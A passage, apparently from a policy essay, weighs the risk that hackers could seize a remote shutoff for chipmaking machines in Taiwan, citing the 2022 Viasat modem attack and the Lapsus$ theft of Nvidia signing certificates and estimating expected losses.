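Any of these calculations could fail if a third party gained control of the switch. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers broke into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent ordinary-looking commands to tens of thousands of customers' modems. The commands overwrote part of the modems' memory and cut them off. A German company also lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept generating power. The hackers used the vendor's own system for maintaining the modems, so they didn't need a purpose-built kill switch.

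In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole a large amount of Nvidia's data, including two certificates for signing software. Other criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia programs. The certificates had already expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Lapsus$ also tried to blackmail Nvidia into removing a restriction in its products that limited cryptocurrency mining.

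A thief's options depend on how the shutoff is designed. Someone who stole ASML's access to a remote shutoff could stop the machines. If chips need licences to run, a thief with the licensing key could only keep them running. To stop them, the thief would have to block or destroy the licensing service, and the chips' owners would have until their licences expired to get it restored.

China would have a reason to steal a shutoff for TSMC's machines, since a halt would hurt the United States more than China. It could also deny responsibility, because the command would appear to come from ASML. If Flournoy's estimate of $2 trillion in damage in the first year is roughly right, and the damage were spread evenly, a month's stoppage would cost about $170 billion. Even a 1% chance of that each year would mean an expected loss of $1.7 billion a year, not counting the risk of retaliation against the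 wrong country.

McKinney lists avoiding accidental triggering among the advantages of a remote shutoff. A remote shutoff is certainly less prone to accidents than explosives wired to an automatic trigger, but a hacker abroad might be able to activate it, which isn't a risk with explosives in Taiwan. ASML could reduce this risk by requiring someone inside the fab to confirm each command, though in an invasion that person might be unreachable or captured.
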